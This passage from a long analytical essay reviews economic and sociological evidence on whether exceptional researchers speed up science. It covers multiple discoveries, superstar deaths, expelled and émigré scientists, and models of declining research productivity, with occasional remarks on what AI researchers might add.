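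Other Nordic data do not show the plateau. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) compared men's test scores with their earnings in Finland and Norway. According to its abstract, as quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution, average ability rises most steeply among the highest earners, and average earnings rise most steeply among the ablest men. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost nobody with a very low score was among the top earners. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that the Finnish curve steepens near the top with either percentiles or standardised values, so the choice of scale does not explain the steepening.

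It is unclear why Sweden would differ from its neighbours. Pay is also a poor measure of discovery, and a plateau in pay among Swedish executives and lawyers would be weak evidence about mathematicians.

### Early stars and later stars

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, appear to contradict the Olympiad results. They review evidence on nearly 35,000 top performers in science, music, chess and sport. They conclude that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are nearly 90 percent different people, and that among the very best adults, the highest performers had usually done worse than the others when young. For example, 330 winners of the Nobel Prize in physics or chemistry ranked lower in citations early on than 1,595 nominees who never won.

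The 90 percent figure is compatible with a very strong link between early and later success. Of the athletes who compete internationally as juniors, 82 percent never do so as adults, and 72 percent of adult internationals did not compete internationally as juniors. But Güllich and colleagues also estimate that the odds of reaching the adult level are 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other young athletes. Junior internationals make up fewer than 1 percent of young athletes, so the rest produce most adult internationals even though few of them succeed. The same pattern appears in mathematics, where former Olympiad contestants have won only about 13 percent of the major prizes, but a gold medallist is far more likely than anyone else to win one.

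Some of the overlaps are also small because of how the groups are defined. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1 percent of children on ability tests and the top 5 percent of adult earners are 99 percent different people. The second group is five times as large as the first, so the figure would be 80 percent even if all of those children became top earners.

The negative relation among the very best is harder to explain. The psychologist Michel Nivard attributes it to selection, in a criticism quoted in *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne. To see how this could happen, suppose scientists get scores from 1 to 5 for their early work and for their best later work, the two scores are unrelated, and only people with a total of at least 8 become eminent enough to study. Eminent scientists with a 5 for later work then have an average early score of 4, while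 those with a 3 for later work must all have an early score of 5. The two scores are therefore negatively related among eminent scientists, even though they are unrelated among scientists as a whole. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes the same general objection to research on elite performers.

Güllich and colleagues reply that restricted range and the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones could weaken a positive relation but not reverse it. They are right if the sample includes everyone above a certain adult level and early performance does not affect who gets in. But early performance could well affect Nobel nominations. A chemist who became famous young may collect nominations for work that falls just short of deserving the prize, whereas a late developer needs an outstanding discovery to be noticed. Chess is a better test, because ratings alone decide who is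 in the world's top ten. In a comparison of only 24 players, those who reached the top three had been 62 rating points behind the others at age 14.

If the pattern is real, it concerns early achievement rather than early ability. Nobel laureates had also worked in more disciplines than winners of lesser awards. Someone who spends his twenties learning a second field may publish less at first without being less able. Güllich and colleagues provide no evidence that future laureates did worse than their rivals on reasoning tests.

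### Why an IQ scale has no natural unit

All these studies measure ability by comparing people with each other. Aghion and colleagues, for instance, set the average score of each year's conscripts to 100 and the standard deviation to 15. A score of 130 means that a man scored two standard deviations above that year's average. It doesn't mean that he can reason 30 percent better than the average man, because these scores can't be compared as ratios the way heights can.

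Stretching the upper part of a test's scale would leave everyone in the same order but change the apparent return to each extra point. Within the human range, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing groups, such as the top 5 percent and the middle. They cannot do this above the best human. On a bell curve, an IQ of 200 corresponds to one person in 76 billion, about nine times the number now alive, so no sample of people could show what such a score means or what someone with it would discover. Tests also have a maximum score, so anyone who solves all six Olympiad problems gets 42 points, even if they could have solved much harder ones.

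Speed does have a natural unit. A mathematician who proves in one hour what takes a colleague two is twice as fast, and a machine's speed could be compared in the same way. But none of these studies converts test scores into speed, and there may be no general way to do so, because a slower person will never solve some problems.

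## Whether top scientists can be replaced

Test scores can predict how many papers, patents or prizes a person will have. But that output overstates how much the person sped up their field if someone else would soon have made the same discoveries. It can also understate the contribution of a leading scientist who helps co-authors and students produce work that doesn't carry the scientist's name.

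### Credit and acceleration

Suppose a chemist discovers a catalyst that saves industry $10 million a year for 50 years, and that a rival would have found it two years later. She gets credit for the full $500 million. Without her, industry would have lost only the first two years of savings, which is $20 million, or 4 percent of the total. Her contribution is worth that $20 million plus whatever her rival achieves in the time he no longer has to spend on the catalyst.

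Scientists can therefore rank differently by the number of discoveries credited to them than by how much they sped discovery up. If every discovery is worth the same amount per year, someone who makes ten discoveries, each two years early, contributes as much as someone who makes one discovery 20 years early. But a count of discoveries makes the first scientist look ten times as productive.

Small leads can also add up. If a scientist is two years faster than anyone else at each of ten discoveries, and each discovery depends on the one before, the tenth arrives 20 years early. If the discoveries are unrelated, each arrives only two years early. A slightly faster researcher, human or machine, matters much more in a field where many problems must be solved in sequence.

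### Discoveries made more than once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas thought such cases showed that discoveries depend heavily on existing knowledge, not only on exceptional individuals.

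A list of this kind is only a rough guide to how replaceable a scientist is. An entry such as the electric telegraph covers several different devices. The time between discoveries also matters. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them around 1900. Mendel was replaceable in the sense that others did find the laws, but they took more than thirty years. His paper did little to speed up biology in the meantime, because hardly anyone noticed it.

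Merton took the argument further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He proposed that all discoveries are potentially multiples, meaning discoveries that several people make independently. Many appear to have only one discoverer because scientists who learn that someone has beaten them usually drop the work without publishing it. Merton still saw a role for genius, arguing that a great scientist does alone what would otherwise take many lesser ones, as Lord Kelvin did with the 32 discoveries mentioned earlier.

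The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979) that chance alone would produce many multiples, even if no discovery were inevitable. Price had earlier illustrated the idea with 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples attract several hands and others none. If the average number of hands per apple is m, the share of apples that exactly k people reach for is

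e^(−m) × m^k / k!,

which is known as the Poisson distribution. With m = 1, it comes close to the 264 multiples that Merton had classified:

| Number of independent discoverers | Merton's multiples | Chance model, 1,000 possible discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 368 |
| 1 | – | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

In this model, 368 of the 1,000 people reach for an apple that nobody else chooses. If one scientist disappeared, about 37 percent of their discoveries would go unmade in that period, and others would make the remaining 63 percent. Losing a scientist can therefore mean a considerable loss of discoveries even when many discoveries are made independently by more than one person.

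The 37 percent depends on m, which the lists of multiples alone cannot establish because they omit discoveries with one discoverer or none. It also depends on the assumption that every discovery is equally easy to make. Merton's list has 11 discoveries with six or more discoverers, while the model predicts one, so some discoveries were probably much easier than others. For a problem so hard that m is 0.1, the chance that nobody else solves it is 90 percent. If top scientists spend most of their time on such problems, they are harder to replace than the average suggests.

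### Scooped projects

Modern records let researchers observe some races directly. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in a shared database, usually before publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that had worked on the same protein, and they didn't have to rely on anyone's memory of who was first.

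Being scooped did less harm than many scientists fear. Most scooped teams still published, and their papers received about a fifth fewer citations than the papers published first. If the first paper receives 100 citations and the second 80, the first has 56 percent of the total.

In such a race, the losing team has nearly finished when the winner publishes, so removing the winner would delay publication of the structure only briefly. But protein structures are unusually easy to duplicate, because several laboratories can pick the same well-defined target and use similar methods. The database also omits teams that gave up before depositing anything, which are the hidden multiples Merton had in mind.

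### Co-authors of scientists who die

A sudden death removes a scientist for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. These 112 came from a group of 10,349 scientists, roughly the top 5 percent of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or similar honours.

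The study followed 5,267 co-authors of the stars who died, about 47 for each star, all of whom held posts at American medical schools. It compared nearly all of them with co-authors of stars who had not died, matched on career stage, publication record and history of collaboration. It gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2 percent relative to the comparison group. Papers written without the star fell by 5.3 percent, so the loss of joint papers explains only part of the decline. The effect took three or four years to become clear, and the co-authors' output did not recover. With 47 co-authors per star, a 5.3 percent loss equals the entire output of about 2.5 average co-authors, a contribution that a count of the star's own papers would leave out.

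Several comparisons suggest that the co-authors lost a source of ideas:

- The quarter of co-authors whose topics were closest to the star's lost about 17 percent of their output, and the others about 6 percent.
- Co-authors of the most-cited stars lost about 11 percent, and co-authors of the rest about 3 percent, although chance could explain this difference more easily.
- Co-authors lost no more when the star had sat on the panels that review government grant applications, or had worked at the same institution.

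The typical star and co-author had written only one paper together, and on average their last joint paper was nine years old. It is surprising that such loose ties mattered so much, and Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out every kind of favour from the star, such as a good word with a journal editor. They also studied only co-authors, so the field as a whole might have lost much less if other scientists took over the dead star's topics.

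### Newcomers to a dead scientist's field

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for those other scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61. Some had been ill for a long time, but the results were similar for sudden deaths.

The researchers defined narrow subfields by subject, without using citations or collaborations. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to find the articles closest to it in subject. A 1998 paper on yeast from the biologist Ira Herskowitz's laboratory, for example, had 72 such neighbours. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. For comparison, the researchers built 31,142 subfields in the same way around similar papers by living stars, published in the same journals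 and years.

After a star died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the increase outweighed the decrease. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, not counting the star's own, collaborators would go from 11 papers to about 9, and everyone else from 89 to about 97. The total would rise by about 5 percent, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

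Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield. They addressed its central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere and rarely built on the star's work. Their papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

These results are consistent with the losses among co-authors. The study of co-authors tracked people across all their work, while the study of subfields tracked topics, whoever worked on them. A co-author can lose a valuable source of ideas while an outsider sees an opportunity. Collaborators' output fell more within the subfields (20.7 percent) than across all their work (8.2 percent), which suggests that some moved to other topics, though the two samples differ.

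The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their additional papers in the dead star's subfields replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The number of papers across all subfields therefore falls by the star's own papers plus any decline in the co-authors' output. The newcomers' highly cited work may make up for some of this loss, but nobody knows what they would have discovered in the fields they left.

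Stars may also have been holding newcomers back. Newcomers arrived mainly in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. Few stars could have excluded them formally, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a grant panel and another three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders hesitated to challenge a famous scientist. More newcomers arrived where the star's work had been losing momentum, and somewhat fewer where the star's collaborators controlled funding or formed a close group.

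These scientists died near the end of distinguished careers, so their deaths are weak evidence of what would happen if the same people were removed at 30. In the Inverse article *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, Graff Zivin said, "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science." A star may have opened up the field in which newcomers later replace him.

### Scientists expelled from Germany

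In April 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scholars from German universities. Within two years, about 14 percent of physicists, 13 percent of chemists and 18 percent of mathematicians had lost their posts, among them Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, so economists can measure how the losses affected those who stayed.

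Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at the 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists whose departments lost excellent colleagues to dismissals published no less than those whose departments lost nobody. But losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. The loss affected only people who had written with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years, so old collaborations mattered less than they did among the American life scientists.

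Doctoral students also suffered. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger used the expulsion of mathematics professors to estimate what good teachers contribute. When the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher, its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors, benefits that are not counted in the professors' own publication records.

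In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared how the dismissals and Allied bombing affected whole departments. Losing 10 percent of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. The loss of star scientists was especially damaging. One caution, from a London School of Economics blog post on the study, is that research now depends much more on expensive equipment.

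The departments declined for a long time even though the remaining colleagues were unaffected. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, explain that the departments filled the vacant posts with weaker scientists because they could not find people of the same quality. This is good evidence that top scientists are hard for one university to replace. The loss to science as a whole was smaller, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad.

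### Chemists who came to America

Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States. Moser and colleagues used patents to test whether these émigrés changed American invention. They compared the 60 classes of American patents in which the émigrés had patented with the 106 classes in which only others among the 535 had. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes.

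The émigrés might have entered fields that were about to grow anyway, so the researchers used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when no one could have chosen a field with emigration to America in mind. This method gave an increase of 71 percent. The larger figure is consistent with historical accounts that antisemitism kept refugees out of the most promising American fields.

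The growth came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already active in these fields did not become more productive. Unlike the newcomers to dead scientists' subfields, the new inventors do not seem to have simply moved from neighbouring fields, although they may have given up other kinds of work.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution. The data cover about 1.37 million patents that American inventors received from 1920 to 1970. If the émigrés' patent classes were of average size, a 31 percent increase would mean something like 2,000 additional patents a year, whereas the émigrés themselves received about ten a year at their peak. The 26 professors are unlikely to have caused the whole increase. Moser and colleagues point out that younger refugee chemists worked in the same fields, so the estimate probably includes the effect of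 a larger migration. The estimate also shrank most when they allowed for trends that had begun before 1933.

### Soviet mathematicians and limited places

The collapse of the Soviet Union seems to have had the opposite effect on American mathematicians. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) used the different specialities that the two countries had developed during decades of isolation. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 for every American one in statistics. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians later emigrated, and about 30 percent of them settled in the United States, according to a 2012 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

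After the Soviet émigrés arrived, Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work published less and wrote fewer exceptional papers than other American mathematicians. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the lost American output, but the total showed no sign of growing much. Students of the émigrés did better than other students at the same universities, but this gain was smaller than the losses among students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-like fields.

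Excellent mathematicians could improve the field without increasing its total number of papers, because university posts and journal space were limited. Suppose a field has 100 posts, each holder publishes one paper a year, and people without a post stop publishing. If ten brilliant émigrés take ten of the posts, the field still produces 100 papers a year, even if their papers contain much better mathematics.

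Citations do not solve this problem, because attention is limited too. If mathematicians read and cite a fixed number of papers, a citation to an émigré's theorem replaces a citation to someone else's. Fewer papers by Americans could then count as exceptional by citations, even if the mathematics in them were no worse. Borjas and Doran found signs of both kinds of competition. The effects in each country depended on how many émigrés arrived and how closely its mathematicians were connected to the international market for publications.

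Chemical invention had no comparable limit, because the number of patents is not fixed. Moser and colleagues also counted both new and established inventors, whereas the American losses in mathematics were among people already in the field or training to enter it. The two results therefore do not necessarily mean that only chemists inspire others. An AI system would not take anyone's professorship merely by proving theorems, but its papers would still compete with human ones for readers.

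### Whom scientists cite

The Ortega hypothesis, named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, holds that science advances largely through many small contributions by unremarkable specialists, and that the great discoveries depend on them. The name is somewhat unfair to Ortega, who thought that geniuses create the framework within which ordinary people can do useful laboratory work.

The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea that breakthroughs depend on a mass of minor work in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). If the idea were right, important papers would cite many little-known scientists. The Coles found that important papers mostly cite other important papers by a small elite, and that even minor papers rely heavily on the same elite. They suggested that science might progress just as fast with fewer scientists.

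Citations are weak evidence for that conclusion. A physicist may use a detector that hundreds of people improved over decades and cite none of them. Scientists also cite papers they have not read, and because of cumulative advantage, a famous scientist can get the citations when a lesser-known one did similar work. All of this makes the elite's contribution look larger than it is. Even perfectly fair citations would measure credit for a discovery, not how much a scientist sped it up.

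## Falling research productivity across whole fields

Economists can measure how fast a whole field advances without deciding who deserves the credit. They have found that many fields employ far more researchers than they once did but advance no faster, which is the main counterevidence to the idea that better researchers would bring enormous gains. *Scientific stagnation*, an essay on diminishing returns in science, describes this as a common objection to forecasts of runaway technological change. Even exponential growth in computing power might not speed up progress if the remaining problems get harder at the same rate.

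### Growth as effort times productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

If 1,000 researchers raise wheat yields by 2 percent a year, and forty years later it takes 10,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues usually calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average wage of college-educated men, so that higher salaries do not count as more research. One of those colleagues, Charles Jones, is a different economist from Benjamin Jones, whose model of bottlenecks came up earlier.

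| What improves | Period | Research effort rose | Research productivity fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Density of computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969 to 2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969 to 2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969 to 2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969 to 2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
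| New drugs approved | 1970 to 2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold |

For the whole economy, the measure is total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Its growth rate fell by almost half while research effort rose 23-fold. At that pace, research productivity halves about every 13 years.

The crop figures include only research on seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on protecting crops from weeds and pests, effort rises much less, and research productivity for cotton increases slightly. But an OECD book on AI in science reports that progress in American farming has also slowed by broader measures, and that climate and pests do not easily explain the slowdown. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues took the years of life saved through progress against a disease and divided them by the number of articles or clinical trials about it. For cancer, this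 ratio rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

Research productivity has also fallen outside the United States. A follow-up by Böing and Hünermund (2020), cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method to companies in China and Germany and found a decline.

Research productivity is more likely to show a decline when progress is measured in percentages. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. The first commercial microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling the count meant adding 2,300. Doubling the count on a chip with 2.3 billion transistors means adding a million times as many, and it takes 18 times as many researchers the same two years. Measured by the number of transistors added, chip researchers have become vastly more productive.

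These figures reflect how much harder the problems have become over time, and they don't measure how much skill matters among researchers who face the same problems. Even if a chip designer today adds an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one did in 1971, the best designer today may still add ten times as much as a typical colleague.

### Why ideas might get harder to find

Benjamin Jones proposed one cause in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. Researchers can respond by studying longer, specialising more narrowly or working in larger teams. American patents show signs of all three. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, the average team grew by about 17 percent per decade, and inventors became less likely to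 switch fields.

Later starts alone can explain little of the 41-fold decline, since someone who begins research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of a career. Most of the burden would have to come from narrower expertise and the difficulty of combining it. AI systems may largely avoid this problem, because a single system can learn from the literature of every field and its developers can copy it without training each copy from scratch.

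Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) presented a different kind of evidence in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. A paper is disruptive, in their sense, if later authors who cite it no longer cite the work it was based on. Their index is

(F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and its references, and R the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1. Across 45 million papers, the average fell by between 92 and 100 percent from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. Across 3.9 million patents, it fell by between 79 and 92 percent from 1980 to 2010.

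Errors in the data may explain much of this. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that some papers have no references in the database, often because nobody recorded them. The database then can't show later papers citing those references, so B and R are zero and the paper scores 1, the maximum, if it is cited at all. Suppose 20 percent of papers from 1945 have missing references, 1 percent of papers from 2010 do, and every other paper scores 0. The average then falls from 0.20 to 0.01, or by 95 percent, although science has not changed. When Holst and colleagues removed papers without references, most of the decline disappeared.

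Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains even when they use their critics' data and exclusions, and that the critics' database has almost three times as many papers without references as their own. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) raise a separate problem. Reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to share a reference with the paper it cites, which lowers the index. The reported size of the decline is therefore not credible, though a smaller decline may be real.

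Even the original result is weak evidence about skill. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. We would expect this if the additional papers came mostly from less able researchers, but also if breakthroughs had become harder.

### What extra skill adds as ideas get harder to find

Economists describe the production of ideas with a formula known as the idea production function:

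growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of knowledge, S is research effort, and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the growth rate, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, each further 1% gain in knowledge takes more effort than the last.

Suppose that all researchers permanently become m times as skilled, and that each then counts as m ordinary researchers. Growth is at first m^λ times as fast. But knowledge soon exceeds the level it would otherwise have reached, so A^(−β) shrinks and the extra growth fades. Once growth returns to its old rate, the smaller A^(−β) offsets the larger S^λ. A^β is then m^λ times as high as it would have been, so A is m^(λ/β) times as high.

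Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and estimate a β of about 3.1 for the US economy. A tenfold gain in skill would then raise the level of A by a factor of 10^(1/3.1), or only 2.1, in the long run. If research effort keeps growing by 4.3 percent a year, its average rate in their data, the path looks like this:

| Years after skill rises tenfold | Growth, compared with no gain | Level of A, compared with no gain | Lead, in years of ordinary progress |
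|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | the same | 0 |
| 10 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 33 |
| 20 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 42 |
| 50 | 1.1 times | 2.0 times | 51 |
| Eventually | the same | 2.1 times | 54 |

The first decade brings 43 years' worth of ordinary progress. The eventual lead of 54 years doesn't depend on β, because it is the time research effort needs to grow tenfold at 4.3 percent a year. After that time, a world without the gain in skill would have as much effective research as the world with it had at the start. β determines how much progress those 54 years amount to. For computer chips, whose density grew by about 35 percent a year, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of only about 0.2, so the same gain in skill would eventually make chips 100,000 times as dense as they would otherwise be, if physics allowed it.

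If research effort stopped growing, skill would matter more. Reaching any given level of A would then take a fixed total amount of effort, so with λ = 1, researchers who are ten times as skilled would always get there in a tenth of the time, even as falling research productivity slowed both worlds down. All these calculations hold m fixed, which would be wrong for AI research if progress there made the AI researchers more skilled.

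λ is harder to interpret for skill than for numbers. Suppose λ is 0.5 because researchers often pick the same problems. Hiring ten times as many then raises growth only 3.2-fold. But one researcher who works ten times as fast does not duplicate her own results, so making everyone ten times as fast could raise growth by more than 3.2 times, and perhaps by nearly ten. The formula has no separate term for this difference, because it counts a better researcher as several ordinary ones.

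The data provide little information about λ and β separately. When research effort and knowledge both grow steadily, the growth rate of A equals λ/β times the growth rate of S, so we can estimate only the ratio from a long, smooth record. That ratio is enough to calculate the eventual gain, m^(λ/β), but not the initial acceleration, m^λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) tried several statistical methods on US productivity, computer chess and other software, and concluded that better statistics alone cannot overcome poor measurements and uncertainty about the right model.

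### Patents per research dollar

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent challenge to Bloom and colleagues, separates the discovery of ideas from their effect on the economy. It links patents to the census records of all American companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. The data show the familiar pattern of research spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. The paper then tests whether companies had become worse at producing patents.

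Earlier economists noticed that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar also fell among publicly traded companies, but rose among all companies. Citations from other firms and breakthrough patents per dollar rose in both groups. This is partly because invention moved out of manufacturing. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent, so a study of manufacturers would miss most of the important inventions of the 2010s.

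Within a given company, additional research spending also became more effective. When a company spent 10 percent more on research, it produced about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.7 percent more by the 2010s. These are correlations, and a company may spend more just when it has promising ideas. That would bias both estimates, but it could explain the increase between them only if companies had come to time their spending this way more often.

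Fort and colleagues found that the connection between the growth of each company's patents and the growth of its sales per worker did not weaken. This is evidence against the explanation that patenting became easier and the patents were worth less. The growth that companies achieved for reasons other than their own patents did decline, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit less than they used to from each other's ideas. If so, better researchers would still make more inventions, but the wider economy would gain less from them.

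Fort and colleagues disagree with Bloom and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest, because they divide different things by research effort. Fort and colleagues count new ideas, while Bloom and colleagues use the percentage by which new ideas raise the total. If a field adds 100 ideas a year to a stock of 1,000, the stock grows by 10 percent. If the same researchers add 100 ideas a year to a stock of 10,000, it grows by 1 percent, although ideas are no harder to find. In the idea production function, a constant number of equally valuable ideas per researcher corresponds to β = 1. For β to be 0, the number of ideas per researcher would have to rise in proportion to the stock of knowledge. Patents per dollar can therefore increase while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls.

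Patents also cover only some ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may have become harder to find and may matter more for growth.

### More ideas or better ideas

A field can progress by producing more ideas or better ones, but more ideas are a poor substitute for better ones when only the best idea counts. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and researchers use only the best of 1,000. On average, that idea will lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If better researchers raise the average quality by one standard deviation, the best idea improves by the same amount, to 4.2 above the original mean. To match that with ideas of the original quality, the field would need about 50,000 ideas, or roughly 50 times as many. Matching a rise of two standard deviations would take about 7,000 times the original number.

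The comparison also leaves out the work of identifying the best idea. Somebody has to test the candidates, and testing 50,000 takes far more effort than testing 1,000.

However, the factor of 50 depends on the thin tail of the bell curve. Fewer extra ideas are needed to match a fixed improvement in quality when a few ideas are extraordinary. If the quality of ideas has an exponential tail, in which each step up in quality cuts the share of ideas above it by the same factor, only 2.7 times as many ideas would match a rise of one standard deviation. With a power law with an exponent of 3.1, about 20 percent more are enough, because a larger sample then often contains an idea far better than all the others.

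Samuel Kortum built a theory of growth on this kind of search in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). In his model, each unit of research yields a random new technique, which is useful only if it beats the best one so far. As the best technique improves, a new one beats it less often, so research productivity falls even though neither the researchers nor the supply of techniques has got worse.

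If the quality of ideas follows a power law with exponent a, the quality of the best of N draws, A, is proportional to N^(1/a). A's growth rate is the number of new draws divided by a times N. Since N is proportional to A^a, this is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = a. On this reading, the β of 3.1 for the US economy describes the tail of the distribution of ideas, and doubling the quality of the best technique takes 2^3.1, or 8.6, times as many draws.

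Now suppose that better researchers double the quality of every technique they draw. The best technique then doubles in quality too, which would otherwise have required 8.6 times as many draws, or 32 times as many with a β of 5. So the harder ideas are to find, the more ordinary researchers it takes to match a given proportional improvement in the quality of ideas. A high β makes additional researchers less useful, but it does not reduce the value of better ideas in the same way.

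In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones explains how steady growth is possible without a power law. He treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. N ingredients can be combined in 2^N ways, so each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. The best of 2^N draws is roughly proportional to N if the draws come from a distribution with an exponential tail, and to the square root of N if they come from a bell curve. In both cases, if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the quality of the best recipe does too.

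To double the quality of the best recipe, researchers would need twice as many ingredients in the first case and four times as many in the second. But this assumes that they find the best of all the combinations. Even 50 ingredients make about a quadrillion recipes, far more than anyone could test, so a researcher with the judgement to pick the promising ones would be very valuable. The model leaves out this judgement, which is a large part of research taste.

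### Whether researchers have become less able

Research productivity could also fall because the average researcher is less able than before. A growing profession usually has to accept people it would once have turned away. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Over that period, the number of researchers grew more than sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

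The method of Bloom and colleagues largely misses this effect. If researchers and other graduates become less able, their average wage falls relative to the price of a given amount of ability, so dividing research spending by that wage gives something close to a head count.

Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings, in a model where people choose whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers. Two patterns in the data determine most of the result:

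- Earnings became more unequal among both researchers and other graduates. A profession that adds weaker members to its strong ones would show this pattern.
- In surveys between 2010 and 2015, researchers who were about to leave research earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed. People on the margin of the profession thus seem to be weaker than its average member.

Almost all of the estimated decline comes from growth in the share of workers with a college education, from about 10 percent to 37 percent. But a smaller share of graduates worked in research in 2017 than in 1960, which slightly raised the average ability of researchers.

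If the estimate is right, much of the fall in research productivity is temporary, because average ability stops falling once the share of researchers in the workforce stops rising. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that long-run growth would be 1.85 times as high as a simple head count predicts. Their head count gives a β of 1.8 for this period, and correcting for ability lowers it to about 1. A tenfold gain in skill would then eventually raise the level of A about tenfold, rather than 3.6-fold. A β of 1 also means that a researcher of given ability still adds about as much to productivity in absolute terms as in 1960, though a smaller percentage.

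In the appendix to a later version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) report a slightly larger decline, 52.6 percent from 1960 to 2021, and evidence that does not depend on earnings. American scientists and engineers born in the early 1980s had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those born around 1960, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also had about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu note that less experience or the burden of knowledge could also explain the drop in citations.

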